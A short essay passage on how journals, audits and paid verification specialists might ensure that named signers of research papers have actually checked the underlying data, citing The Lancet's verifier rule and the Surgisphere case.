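Measures that can stop a paper from appearing are the most likely to work. A company that wants to announce a result in a respected journal has a reason to satisfy the journal's checks, even if none of its staff care about citations. Those checks don't affect someone who is content to post the paper on their own website. The audits that Barnett and colleagues simulated would also miss many of these signers, because the simulation covered only laboratories with at least 50 papers and the audits would draw on publicly funded groups.

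Institutions could instead pay someone to check. The Hastings Center suggests they may need AI-validation specialists. A specialist's pay wouldn't have to depend on whether the paper was published, so they would have less reason than the signer to overlook a problem. But an institution that wanted the publicity could pressure its own specialist, and many one-time authors have no institution.

For company research, *The Lancet* requires at least one of the named verifiers to come from the academic team, if there is one. That person has an academic reputation to protect, but so did Mehra, who signed without seeing Surgisphere's raw data. The rule improves on that arrangement only if the journal makes sure that the academic has examined the data.
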